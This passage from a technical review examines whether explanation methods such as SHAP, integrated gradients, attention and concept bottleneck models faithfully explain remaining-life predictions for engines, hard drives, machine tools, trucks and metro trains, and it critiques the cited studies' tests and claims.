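Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, tested faithfulness more directly. If a heat map marks the readings that a network relies on, removing them should change the prediction a lot. They trained small convolutional, LSTM and Transformer networks on FD001 and FD003, with windows of 30 cycles and a cap of 125. They did not test SHAP, because of the cost of running KernelSHAP on every sensor at every time step. Instead, they compared three other methods:

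- Integrated gradients started from a window of zeros and took 24 steps towards the engine's readings.
- Occlusion set one sensor to zero for three cycles at a time and recorded how far the estimate changed.
- Attention came from the Transformer, which calculates a weight for each cycle in the window to determine how much information to draw from it.

The attention weights vary by cycle but not by sensor, so the researchers gave every sensor the same score within a cycle. Attention can also mislead about which cycles matter, because a cycle with a large weight contributes little to the output if the values the network computes from it are close to zero.

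The deletion test sets the highest-scoring cells of the heat map to zero and measures the change in the estimate. The insertion test starts with a window of zeros, restores only the highest-scoring cells and measures how far the estimate is from the original. The two tests measure what Sarpong and Commey call comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The results below are averages for 40 FD001 test engines, with 20% of the cells deleted or restored.

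| Method | Network | Change after deletion (cycles) | Remaining gap after insertion (cycles) | Correlation after adding noise | Correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | LSTM | 35.8 | 11.7 | 0.981 | 0.634 |
| Occlusion | LSTM | 35.3 | 10.7 | 0.980 | 0.559 |
| Attention | Transformer | 12.6 | 39.1 | 0.982 | not tested |

Nguyen and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or occlusion for maintenance reports and advise against using attention to single out a sensor. The advice against attention is sound regardless of the test results, because attention scores cannot distinguish between sensors. The faithfulness comparison is weaker than it looks, for several reasons.

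Attention was measured on a Transformer, which may respond less to zeros than the LSTM does, whichever cells are deleted. The shape of the deletion also differs. If 14 sensors remain after the constant ones are dropped, a window has 420 cells, and 20% of them is 84. The integrated gradients test can delete the 84 most influential cells from anywhere in the window. The attention test has to delete six whole cycles, which leaves 24 cycles with every sensor intact, and the network can still detect wear from those. Running integrated gradients on the same Transformer, and deleting six random cycles from its input, would show how much of the gap is due to attention itself.

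The researchers don't report results from random deletion for the LSTM either. A change of 35 cycles would be strong evidence that the maps are faithful if deleting a random 20% of cells changed the LSTM's estimate by 5, but if random deletion changed it by 30, the maps would be little better than chance.

Integrated gradients and occlusion also have an advantage in the deletion test because they use the same reference, zero. The test sets the top-ranked cells to zero, occlusion ranks cells by what happens when they become zero, and integrated gradients scores each cell relative to zero. Suppose a model's estimate is 100 − 10x₁ − 10x₂ flights and an engine has readings of 3 and 1. Compared with an average engine, whose readings are both zero, the attributions are −30 and −10. Compared with a new engine, whose readings are 0 and −4, they are −30 and −50. The second explanation correctly accounts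 for the 80-flight difference between this engine and a new one. But setting sensor 2 to zero changes the estimate by only 10 flights, compared with 30 for sensor 1, so the deletion test would treat ranking sensor 2 first as a mistake.

Like interventional SHAP, the deletion test creates inputs that no real engine could produce, so the estimate may change because the input is unrealistic, not because the network relied on the deleted reading.

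This problem may be worse in FD002 and FD004, which have six operating conditions. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the deletion test on these subsets, using 20 engines and one LSTM per subset. With occlusion, the estimate changed by 61 cycles in FD002 and 52 in FD004; with integrated gradients, it changed by 42 and 35. If they scaled each sensor over all conditions together, as they did for FD001, zero is an average of readings at sea level and at altitude, and may not match any condition the engines flew in. Part of the larger change could then come from contradictory flight conditions.

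One alternative is to retrain the model on the altered data after the deletion. *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (2025) describes such a test on force curves from a manufacturing process. The researchers altered the phase of the curve that their explanation marked as important, using three different replacement values, and compared the retrained models with the original. But as with the bypass ratio in FD002, a retrained model may get the same information from other readings, so the comparison does not show how much the original model depended on the deleted ones.

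### Noise, retraining and faithfulness

Nguyen and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to inputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1. All three methods produced almost the same map as before, with correlations of 0.98. Attention, the least faithful method by the deletion test, had the highest correlation, so this test did not help to choose between the methods. The researchers describe the noise level as a convention, not taken from a real sensor's specifications.

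Retraining changed the maps much more. A second LSTM, trained from a different random start, produced maps whose correlation with the first network's was 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. Neither method involves random draws, so the disagreement must come from differences between the two networks. Only one pair was compared, so another pair might agree more or less.

A faithful explanation can change after retraining because, when two sensors are interchangeable, the new network may rely on the other one. An engineer could check for this by deleting the first network's top cells from the second network's input. If this changes the second network's estimate much less than deleting the second network's own top cells does, the networks rely on different readings.

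A faithful explanation can also change under slight noise. Suppose a decision tree uses sensor 1 when the throttle is below 60% and sensor 2 when it is above. At 59.9%, a tiny error in the throttle reading can change which sensor the model uses, and a faithful map has to change with it. Smoothing the map would make it more stable but hide the model's fragility at that point.

Benguessoum, Lourenço and colleagues, in *Through the Lens of Explainability*, found that greater accuracy can come with less stable explanations on real failures. They predicted how many more runs seven industrial furnaces would complete before failing, and explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation. Average sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so lower values mean more stable explanations.

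| Network | RMSE (runs) | Average sensitivity | Sparseness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 36.6 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 4.85 |
| LSTM | 16.9 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 4.32 |
| LSTM with attention | 9.6 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 4.50 |

The convolutional network was the least accurate but had the most stable explanations. Benguessoum and colleagues present this as a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but the network may simply have responded too little to its inputs. A network that always predicted 100 runs would have perfectly stable explanations, because every input would score zero. The researchers also describe the convolutional network's explanations as simpler, which contradicts their own figures. Its explanations scored lowest on sparseness, which is higher when a few inputs get most of the credit, and highest on complexity, which is higher when many inputs share the credit.

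### Faults with known answers

If researchers cause a fault themselves, they know where it is and can check whether an explanation identifies it correctly. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, ran this check on data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for research. The data cover 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal running and four days of staged attacks. The researchers trained networks to detect anomalies, ranked the 51 components with several methods, and calculated the average share of attacked components that appeared in the top three.

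| Method | SWaT, 51 variables | MSDS, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Three components chosen at random | 0.059 | 0.300 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.311 |
| Shapley values for groups of inputs (ShaTS) | 0.393 | 0.915 |
| Conditional attribution, best version | 0.537 | 0.956 |

MSDS contains measurements from a network of computers with deliberately introduced faults. The row for random choice is 3 divided by the number of variables. By this standard, KernelSHAP did no better than guessing on either data set. Mishra and colleagues propose replacing a sensor's readings with those from normal periods in which the other sensors behaved similarly. This avoids many of the impossible combinations that KernelSHAP creates.

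The large improvement from grouping inputs suggests that much of KernelSHAP's difficulty came from the number of inputs. Each window has 50 time steps and 2,550 separate readings. If KernelSHAP scored each reading individually from a few thousand samples, the scores would be mostly sampling error. The researchers may also have put less effort into tuning KernelSHAP because it was a baseline they wanted to beat.

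A faithful explanation can score low because the test evaluates the detector and the explanation together. Suppose an attacker falsifies a tank's level reading and the control system responds by switching on a pump. If the detector reacts to the pump, a faithful explanation identifies the pump and gets no credit. Even the best method missed every attacked component in 14 of 36 attacks.

Mishra and colleagues also added artificial errors, including drift, spikes and signal loss, to real sensor data from a blast furnace. They report that their method consistently found the altered sensors, but give no success rate and no comparison with SHAP.

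In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP with integrated gradients on a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman Process. An LSTM identified which of the plant's predefined disturbances had occurred. When the temperature of the reactor's cooling water varied, both methods ranked the reactor's temperature, the temperature of the cooling water leaving it and the cooling-water valve highest, which fits the cause.

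The methods differed on four disturbances. When the composition of a feed stream varied, SHAP highlighted the compressor's power and the temperature of the separator's cooling water, while integrated gradients highlighted the reactor's cooling water and its valve. Gravanis and colleagues judged SHAP more informative because the variables it highlighted had moved further from normal. This movement shows that the disturbance strongly affected those variables, but the classifier may still have relied on others. The plant's designers never disclosed the cause of one of the four disturbances, so the explanations for it can't be checked against a known answer.

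Synthetic data allow more exact tests. The software in *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) adds a distinctive pattern at a known place in a background signal, then measures how well a heat map highlights it. *GroupSegment-SHAP* reports a similar test in which its own maps overlapped most with the planted patterns, scoring 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper acknowledges that the patterns had the same block structure as its explanations, which may have favoured its method.

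*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) includes two inputs of pure noise in its synthetic data. Some SHAP methods assigned importance to them, while the paper's own method and a permutation-based one did not. When an explanation assigns importance to a noise input, the explanation may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model has fitted the noise. Replacing the noise with new random values and checking whether the predictions change can distinguish the two cases.

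None of these known-answer tests involves remaining life, but one would be easy to run on simulated engines. A researcher could add a drift to one sensor in the test data, change nothing else and rerun the trained network. Any change in the estimate must then come from that sensor. In the two-sensor example, the drifting sensor's SHAP value fell by exactly as much as model f's estimate. In a network where sensors interact, the other SHAP values may change too, but if a method attributed no more to the drifting sensor than before, that result would need an explanation.

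To check whether the explanations help locate damage, a second test would compare the heat maps for engines with worn fans with those for engines with worn turbines, at the same remaining life and in similar flight conditions. N-CMAPSS makes this possible because it records the hidden condition of every component. If the maps look the same, they may still describe the network correctly, but a mechanic could not use them to decide which part to open.

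## Hard drives, machine tools and other equipment in service

A researcher can look up which part of a simulated engine wore out and on which flight the engine failed. Records of machines in use instead show when somebody repaired or replaced a part, which may be long before it would have failed, and they often leave out what was wrong with it.

### Half a million hard drives

Hard drives are among the few machines with thousands of publicly recorded real failures. The storage company Backblaze has published daily records of its drives since April 2013. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, counted 31,881 failures among 504,624 drives. Data centres store data redundantly, so a failed drive rarely endangers anyone, and a wrong prediction does far less harm than it would for an aircraft engine.

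The records contain SMART attributes, measurements that a drive records about itself, such as temperature, hours of use and the number of damaged sectors on its disks. Backblaze counts a drive as failed if it stops working or staff remove it because it seems about to fail. A model trained on these records therefore partly learns when staff replace drives. According to *Interpretable Predictive Maintenance for Hard Drives* (2021), Backblaze uses five SMART attributes as signs of coming failure. If staff removed every drive that passed a certain limit on these attributes, a model could score well by learning only that limit. *The Life and Death of SSDs and HDDs* (2020) examined drives from Backblaze and Google and found no evidence of such a fixed rule.

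*A Comparative Assessment of eXplainable AI Tools* (Amato, Ferraro and colleagues, 2024; an extended abstract of an earlier journal article) uses SHAP and LIME to explain an LSTM that sorts Backblaze hard drives into four levels of health. The network reads 14 days of nine attributes and predicts the drive's level on the next day. According to a thesis by one of the team (Galli, *Advanced Analytics on Massive Datasets Using Artificial Intelligence*), the data cover 29,878 drives of a single Seagate model, 795 of which failed, from February 2014 to December 2015.

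The researchers labeled drives that survived "Good" throughout. For drives that failed, they divided the last 45 days into "Very Fair", "Warning" and "Alert". They chose the boundaries by looking at how the number of pending sectors, which the drive has trouble reading, changed as failure approached. After that, a failing drive's label depended only on how many days it had left, so the network estimates a range of remaining life instead of an exact number of days.

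The network chose the right level for 99.2% of Good windows, 87.8% of Very Fair, 78.1% of Warning and 84.4% of Alert. It raised a false alarm, meaning Warning or Alert, for 0.72% of healthy windows. If all 29,083 surviving drives ran at once, that rate would produce about 209 false alarms a day, many of them repeats for the same drives, while only about one drive a day actually failed. The reported accuracy may be too high, because Galli describes dividing the data by percentage and does not mention keeping each drive's overlapping windows together.

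### What a technician could learn from the drive explanations

SHAP ranked hours of use first, followed by temperature, seek error rate and the time the disks take to spin up. In the plots for individual drives, the counts of pending and reallocated sectors came last, although both are among Backblaze's five warning signs. Amer and Long found that, across the fleet, drives with any of those five counters above zero failed at a rate of 16.27% a year, compared with 0.40% for the rest.

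One possible reason for the low ranking is that SHAP rankings average over many drives, most of which have error counters at zero. Suppose a damaged-sector counter is above zero in 1% of drives and adds 0.5 to their predicted probability of failure. Its SHAP value is 0.495 for those drives and −0.005 for the others, so its average absolute value is about 0.01. Temperature would rank higher if it shifted every prediction by 0.02, although the counter matters far more for the few drives that have errors.

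In the plot for one drive that the network correctly placed in Alert, the contributions raise the output from about 0.25 to 0.274. With four classes, random guessing would give 0.25. Either the network's output for this drive was barely above chance, or the plot includes only part of the 14-day window.

Both sector counts for that drive were at the bottom of their scale, and temperature contributed most to the alarm. Temperature and hours of use were also the main reasons for a false alarm on another drive. A technician could check the cooling in response to such explanations, but could not use them to tell the true alarm from the false one. Technicians usually replace the whole drive when they suspect a fault, so an explanation is mainly useful for deciding whether to believe the alarm.

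Amato and colleagues state that SHAP outperformed LIME on various measures, but their table shows one win each and a tie:

| Measure | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the same input gets the same explanation | 0% | 100% |
| Stability: similar inputs get similar explanations | 95.5% | 85.5% |
| Separability: different inputs get different explanations | 100% | 100% |

LIME failed the identity test because it draws new random samples each time. Reusing the same samples would fix this without making the explanations more accurate. None of the three measures involves the drive's actual fault, and the researchers leave expert checks of the results to future work.

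### Eight milling machines

Karlsson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remaining Useful Life with Sparse Measurement Data*, tested Bayesian methods on 2013–2022 records from eight computer-controlled milling machines. In a ball-bar test, the machine moves in a circle around a fixed point while a telescopic sensor measures how far its path departs from a perfect circle.

Service reports marked developing faults yellow and faults needing immediate repair red. The researchers set remaining life to zero at each red report, so "failure" here means that a technician judged immediate repair necessary. They capped remaining life at 26 weeks because experts said a fault would not be detectable earlier.

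Some tests were months apart, which left too few to train a network. Karlsson and colleagues therefore summarized each test in 36 numbers and interpolated linearly between successive tests to get weekly values. This gives the network information from later tests, which an operator would not yet have. Suppose a test 20 weeks before failure shows a deviation of 10 micrometres and the test on the day of failure shows 30. The interpolated value five weeks before failure is 25, but an operator at that point would know only the earlier value of 10.

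The study compared Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and an ensemble of 100 networks. The reliability score in the table measures the gap between stated and observed frequencies, so a lower score is better. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training data | Test data | Measure | Dropout | Variational inference | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1, first fault | Machine 1, second fault | RMSE (weeks) | 1.34 | 2.90 | 1.65 |
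| | | Reliability score | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Machine 1, both faults | Machine 2 | RMSE (weeks) | 8.15 | 7.97 | 8.19 |
| | | Reliability score | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Machine 3 | Machine 4 | RMSE (weeks) | 2.98 | 11.85 | 2.96 |
| | | Reliability score | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The ensemble's calibration error was less than half of dropout's in the first experiment and about a seventh of it in the last, but the two tied in the middle one. The ensemble took about 100 times as long to train. The experiments use real faults, but very few of them. The first has nine test windows, all leading up to one fault, with between zero and eight weeks left. Always predicting four weeks would give an RMSE of 2.58, which is lower than variational inference's.

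On machine 2, all three methods failed to detect the deterioration in time and were badly calibrated. The researchers had chosen this machine because its fault and measurements resembled those of machine 1. They suggest that weeks may be a poor measure of wear, since production varies between machines and stops during holidays, and that counting units produced might work better.

A single network trained on all the machines also performed poorly. When the researchers plotted the measurements on a two-dimensional map, those from machines 1 and 3 covered similar areas, but the two machines failed at opposite ends. Readings that came just before failure on one machine were normal on the other.

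### Machines that have not failed yet

Most maintained machines never have a recorded failure date. Of the 504,656 drives in Amer and Long's full count, 6% failed, 70% were still running when the records ended, and 24% left service without a recorded failure. Statisticians call a lifetime with no recorded failure censored, meaning that the true lifetime is at least as long as the observed one, but nobody knows how much longer.

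Leaving out the censored machines makes average life look much too short. Suppose an operator watches ten pumps for up to 1,000 hours. One fails at 400 hours, another at 600, and eight are still running at 1,000. The failed pumps lasted 500 hours on average, but that figure ignores the eight that lasted at least twice as long. Together the ten pumps ran for 9,000 hours with two failures, so if the risk of failure is constant, the estimated average life is 4,500 hours.

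Survival models generalize this calculation. The hazard h(t) is the failure rate at age t among machines that have lasted that long, and H(t) is the total hazard accumulated up to that age. The probability of surviving beyond age t is

S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

The model is fitted by maximizing

log-likelihood = Σ [ δᵢ log h(tᵢ) − H(tᵢ) + H(sᵢ) ],

where tᵢ is the machine's age when observation ends, and δᵢ is 1 if it failed and 0 if it is censored. A censored machine still counts, because it survived all the hazard up to tᵢ. The last term handles machines that were already sᵢ old when the records began, since they could appear in the data only by surviving that long. For the pumps, with a constant hazard λ, the sum is 2 log λ − 9,000λ, which is largest when λ is 2/9,000.

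A machine that has reached age a lasts at least another t hours with probability S(a + t)/S(a). A survival model therefore gives a full distribution of remaining life, as a Bayesian network does, but it can also be trained on data from machines that have not failed.

The standard calculation assumes that censoring carries no information about a machine's condition, which is false whenever mechanics replace the parts that look worst. Amer and Long found that 32% of drives removed singly or in small groups without a failure flag had a SMART warning, compared with 9.5% of drives still in service. Their standard model gave drives an 81% chance of surviving ten years. That estimate fell to 78% when they counted the most suspicious removals as failures, and to 63% when they counted every removed drive with a warning, a case they describe as deliberately severe. The records do not show how long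 the removed drives would have lasted.

### Explaining a survival model

In *SHAP-Driven Explainability in Survival Analysis for Predictive Maintenance Applications*, Kargar-Sharif-Abad, Kharazian and colleagues (2024) applied SHAP to records from 23,550 Scania trucks. The data concern an engine part that the manufacturer calls only Component X. The event in the survival analysis is a repair, and 90.35% of the trucks had none during the study. The researchers randomly chose one set of readings for each truck, to imitate a workshop that lacks the full history.

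They compared four survival models using the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of trucks that a model puts in the right order. Random ordering scores 0.5. A pair is comparable if we know which truck needed a repair first. For example, if truck A was repaired at time 100, the pair is comparable if truck B had not yet needed a repair at 150, but not if B's records stopped at 50 without a repair.

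The best model, a random survival forest, scored 0.758. It uses many decision trees to sort trucks into groups, calculates a survival curve for each group and averages the curves. The traditional Cox model, in which each reading multiplies the hazard by a fixed factor, scored 0.699.

The C-index measures only ranking, so a model that doubled every truck's risk would keep the same score. In Amer and Long's tests on real hard drive failures, decision trees that used monthly SMART data were the best of their models at estimating individual drives' risk over the next year, but predicted about 19% too many failures in total. Forecast ranges for totals can also mislead. For groups of drives of one model in one year, their 95% ranges contained the actual number of failures only 44% of the time when they ignored good and bad years. Allowing for variation shared by the whole fleet or by all drives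 of one model raised this to 92%.

SHAP divides up a single number, while a survival model produces a curve, so somebody has to choose which number to explain. The choice can change the ranking of the inputs. Suppose the accumulated hazard after t weeks is

H(t) = 0.02x₁t + 0.001x₂t²,

where x₁ indicates a small crack and x₂ heavy loads. Both are 1 for this truck and 0 in the background data. After five weeks the crack accounts for 0.1 of the hazard and the loads for 0.025. After 50 weeks the figures are 1.0 and 2.5. A planner choosing between a repair now and one next month needs the explanation for the short period, which a single overall risk score would hide.

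Kargar-Sharif-Abad and colleagues trained a second model, an ordinary random forest, to reproduce the survival forest's risk score for each truck, and applied SHAP to that second model. They do not report how closely the two models agree. The second model also seems unnecessary, since each truck had a single score and KernelSHAP could have explained those scores directly, although with more computation.

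The most important inputs were 666_0 and 309_0, and high values of both raised the predicted risk. Scania had anonymized the names, so a mechanic cannot act on them and outsiders cannot compare them with the physics of the part. If 666_0 is a counter that grows with use, for example, the finding may mean only that more heavily used trucks need more repairs. The researchers nevertheless conclude that addressing the influential features is crucial for preventing failures, which assumes that those features cause the failures. They also recommend involving maintenance engineers in future studies.

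*An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov et al., 2026) also applied SHAP to these trucks, using a model that sorts them into five classes by how close they are to a repair. In the test data, the model put 3,052 trucks in the most urgent class, but 2,928 of them belonged in the least urgent one. That many false alarms may still be worthwhile if a breakdown costs far more than an inspection. But about 96% of the explanations for urgent alarms would be for false ones, and a mechanic who followed them would usually find nothing wrong.

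### Comparing explanations with what mechanics found

The most direct way to test whether an explanation is useful is to compare it with the fault that a mechanic later finds. The closest example is *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction* (Jakobs, Veloso and Gama, 2025), a study of the unit that supplies compressed air to the doors and suspension of metro trains in Porto, Portugal. The trains carry no spare unit, so a failure takes the train out of service. The records cover three months of 2022, and maintenance reports confirm two failures, an air leak in June and an oil leak in July.

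Jakobs and colleagues trained an autoencoder on readings from normal operation and raised an alarm when it reconstructed the readings badly for long enough. It detected the air leak 2 hours 43 minutes before the train's own low-pressure warning, and the oil leak more than two days before. It raised no false alarms, but the researchers report this for settings they found to work on these same two failures.

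Jakobs and colleagues then searched for simple rules that separate the alarm periods from normal running. They used rules instead of SHAP partly because they consider attribution scores ambiguous. The rule for the air leak was a maximum air flow above 16.05 cubic metres an hour, and the rule for the oil leak was a maximum above 16.18. They say the rules give a clear insight into why the failures occurred. The rules are good at detecting that something is wrong, but any reading above 16.18 satisfies both, so a mechanic could not use them to decide whether to look for escaping air or oil.

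García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues (2025) used data from the same operator in *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance*. Their system classifies readings as they arrive, with an accuracy above 99%, and explains its classifications in words and charts. They conclude that the explanations are faithful to how the classifier makes its decisions. This conclusion doesn't cover whether the explanations identify the part that broke.

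Two small searches of the preprint server arXiv for work since January 2025, on wind turbines and on aircraft components, found no study that compared SHAP values with faults found on inspection. Such studies may exist, since the searches did not cover journals outside arXiv and neither was specifically for rail or process plants. One result, *A model agnostic eXplainable AI based fuzzy framework* (2025), is about scheduling engine maintenance but uses the simulated engines of FD001. *CS-SHAP* (2025) checks SHAP against known faults, but in simulated signals where each fault adds its own distinctive component.

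Poor maintenance records may be one reason for the gap, because an attribution cannot be checked against a fault that nobody recorded. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) describes an overload alarm on a motor that turns the turbine into the wind, where the inspector found no defect. In other entries, the inspector found damage but did not record the cause. *Exploratory Semantic Reliability Analysis of Wind Turbine Maintenance Logs* (2025) found that staff often copied the job description word for word into the field meant for observations.

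This gap limits every claim that SHAP helps mechanics find faults in real machines. An operator could start to close it by recording, before each inspection, which part the explanation points to, and comparing that with what the mechanic finds. The explanations would have to do better than always naming the part that fails most often.

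## Engine models built to be readable

SHAP values come from a calculation separate from the model, so somebody has to check whether they describe the model correctly. Another approach is to build a model whose steps an engineer can read. For example, it might first estimate the condition of each engine part, then use those estimates to predict remaining life.

### The argument over explaining opaque models

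Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Her main reason is that an explanation cannot match an opaque model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when.

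This objection applies most directly to surrogates, such as the second model that Kargar-Sharif-Abad and colleagues trained to reproduce their survival forest's risk scores. Exact SHAP values are not meant to reproduce the model, so they are more open to another of Rudin's objections, that an explanation can be correct and still leave out too much to be useful. She would call many such outputs "summaries of predictions".

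Rudin also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate. She finds little difference when the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The team gained more by interpreting the results, which helped them correct errors in the data. Rudin concedes that readable models take more computation and expertise to build. She suggests that regulators could ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least require developers to report the accuracy of readable alternatives.

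The best defence of post-hoc explanations is that they can improve decisions without reproducing the model's reasoning. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgments.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides experimental evidence for this. Siemens factory workers inspected images of electronic products with the help of an AI quality score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of the suspected defect. The workers who saw heat maps had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and faultless products) of 96.3%, compared with 88.6% for the others. They also overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared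 with 86.4% for the others. In a second experiment, heat maps also made radiologists more accurate overall, but those who saw them overruled a smaller share of the AI's wrong predictions (50.8% against 57.7%).

The factory result may not carry over to engines. A worker can check the highlighted spot for a missing component, but a planner who learns that exhaust temperature lowered an estimate by 20 flights has nothing comparable to look at.

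Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared accuracy on 13 real data sets using AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Opaque models averaged 0.917, and a readable model that adds up one curve per input averaged 0.900. A predictor rebuilt from SHAP values in the same form reached 0.895. Selbæk and Hammer think this counts somewhat against Rudin, because an opaque model with SHAP keeps its extra accuracy and conveys nearly as much as the readable model. But they attribute the remaining gap to interactions between inputs, which such curves cannot show, so the curves leave out what makes the opaque model more accurate.

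### A readable formula with a network attached

Kraus and Feuerriegel (2019), in *Forecasting remaining useful life*, built an early compromise for simulated C-MAPSS engines. Their model adds three terms:

estimate = λ(t) + (β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …) + network output.

Here λ(t) is the expected remaining life of an engine that has already flown t flights, based only on how long past engines lasted. The second term multiplies each sensor reading x by a coefficient β. The last term is the output of an LSTM that takes the sensor history as input. An engineer can interpret the first two terms but not the LSTM.

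On 100 test engines, the most accurate version had an average error of 13.3 cycles, compared with 11.2 for an ordinary LSTM and 27.4 for the best model without sensor data on the same split. The most accurate version uses up to 15 summaries of each sensor's history, so it is not the easiest to read. The version with one coefficient per sensor appears to have had an error of 15.1.

The LSTM term accounted for only about 6% of the variance in remaining life, compared with 41% for the sensor term and 17.5% for λ(t). But in the engine that Kraus and Feuerriegel plot, this term took higher values late in life, when a planner most needs to understand the estimate.

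Even the readable coefficients may not describe wear. Hong and colleagues report that corrected core speed falls as C-MAPSS engines wear, so a high reading should lengthen the estimate of remaining life. But the coefficient for core speed is −22.5, so a high reading shortens the estimate. Overlap between sensors can reverse a coefficient's sign, as in the two-sensor example.

Kraus and Feuerriegel also tried fitting the readable terms first and then training the LSTM on the remaining error. This kept the LSTM from influencing the readable terms, but the average error rose to 16.2 cycles.

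### Predicting the worn part first

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts, which are properties that people have named in advance, and then makes its final prediction from them. Forest, Rombach and Fink (2024), in *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied such models to simulated N-CMAPSS engines. The four concepts were whether the fan, the high-pressure compressor, the high-pressure turbine and the low-pressure turbine were worn. The researchers trained the models on 24 engines and tested them on 16 others, each with one worn component. They also trained two opaque networks on the same engines.

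| Model | What the final step receives | RMSE (cycles) | RMSE after inspections | Correct concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 256 unnamed numbers | 6.79 | not possible | none given |
| Opaque network with a separate fault output | 256 unnamed numbers | 6.27 | not possible | 96.0% |
| Yes/no bottleneck | 4 yes/no values | 12.50 | 13.59 | 95.7% |
| Graded bottleneck | 4 values between 0 and 1 | 8.08 | 10.87 | 92.8% |
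| Hybrid bottleneck | 4 graded values and 60 unnamed numbers | 6.65 | 6.39 | 92.9% |
| Concept embedding | 16 numbers for each of 4 concepts | 6.15 | 5.96 | 96.2% |

The yes/no model is the easiest to read and the least accurate. Its final step adds or subtracts a fixed number of flights for each worn part, so an engine with one worn part can get only two estimates, one before the model detects the wear and one after.

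The concept embedding model was about as accurate as the opaque networks. It had a lower error than the network with a fault output on 10 of the 16 engines, but a slightly higher average error (6.37 against 6.23 cycles) in a second test that included engines with two worn turbines. In those engines, the model usually reported only the more worn turbine, so a mechanic who relied on it could overlook the other.

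Training requires labels showing which parts are worn at each point in an engine's record. Forest and colleagues took them from the simulator, counting a part as worn once it had lost about 0.15% of its efficiency or flow. They suggest that in practice experts could supply the labels by inspecting engines after failure. An inspection could identify the worn part but would be unlikely to show on which flight such a small loss occurred.

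An engineer can also correct the labels by hand. Forest and colleagues tested a procedure in which a mechanic inspects a part when its concept value exceeds 0.5. If the part is worn, the engineer sets the value to 1 for that flight and all later ones, and the model recalculates the remaining life. This reduced the concept embedding model's error by 0.19 cycles, which is a small gain for the inspections it requires.

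The same correction raised the graded model's error by 2.79 cycles. That model can use values between 0 and 1 to represent how far wear has progressed, and setting a value to 1 erases this information. The procedure can also only lower the estimate, so it would not help when the model has wrongly reported a part as worn.

### When a concept carries hidden information

Forest and colleagues also trained a graded model with only one concept, fan wear, and applied it to an engine whose only fault was in the low-pressure turbine. The model's fan-wear value rose steadily from 0 to 0.5 as the engine aged, although the fan was healthy. The network had encoded information about remaining life in the fan value. Because the value did not exceed 0.5, the fan still counted as correctly labelled.

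Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, study this problem, known as leakage. It occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where Ĉ is the model's version of a concept, C is the true concept and Y is the quantity to predict. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here, the model's fan value contained more information about remaining life than the fan's true condition did.

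Leakage depends partly on how the model learns. Independent training teaches the two steps separately from the true concepts, so errors in remaining life cannot change what a concept means. Forest and colleagues trained both steps together by minimizing

error in remaining life + 0.1 × error in concepts.

This rewards a network for hiding useful information in a concept as long as the label stays roughly right.

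The concept embedding model can leak information in a way that is harder to see. With fan wear as its only concept, it accurately predicted the life of the engine with the worn turbine, while its fan value correctly stayed near zero. A healthy fan doesn't indicate how long a worn turbine will last, and Forest and colleagues acknowledge that the model stored that information in the numbers behind the "not worn" value. They call the result accurate without leakage, but it is also leakage by Parisini and colleagues' definition. An engineer who read "fan healthy, 12 flights left" would not learn why the model predicted 12.

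*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary. If the named concepts don't contain everything needed for a prediction, a model without leakage will be inaccurate, and its concepts still won't fully explain the outcome. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds properly when a user supplies the true concepts.

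Four yes/no answers do not determine an engine's remaining life, so his premise holds here. The concept embedding model's improvement after inspections also suggests that it responds properly to corrections, but it does not show an engineer what else the estimate depends on. A more direct remedy is to use more informative concepts, such as how worn each part is.

### From sensors to remaining life by rules

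Henry and colleagues do this with a genetic fuzzy tree for N-CMAPSS engines. It is "fuzzy" because a reading can belong partly to two categories, such as medium and high, and "genetic" because a search modelled on evolution chooses some of its settings. For each flight, the tree receives the averages of 13 sensor signals during cruise, corrected for flight conditions and smoothed. It then works in four steps:

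1. Ten sets of rules estimate the loss of efficiency and flow in each of the five components. Each set uses three sensors.
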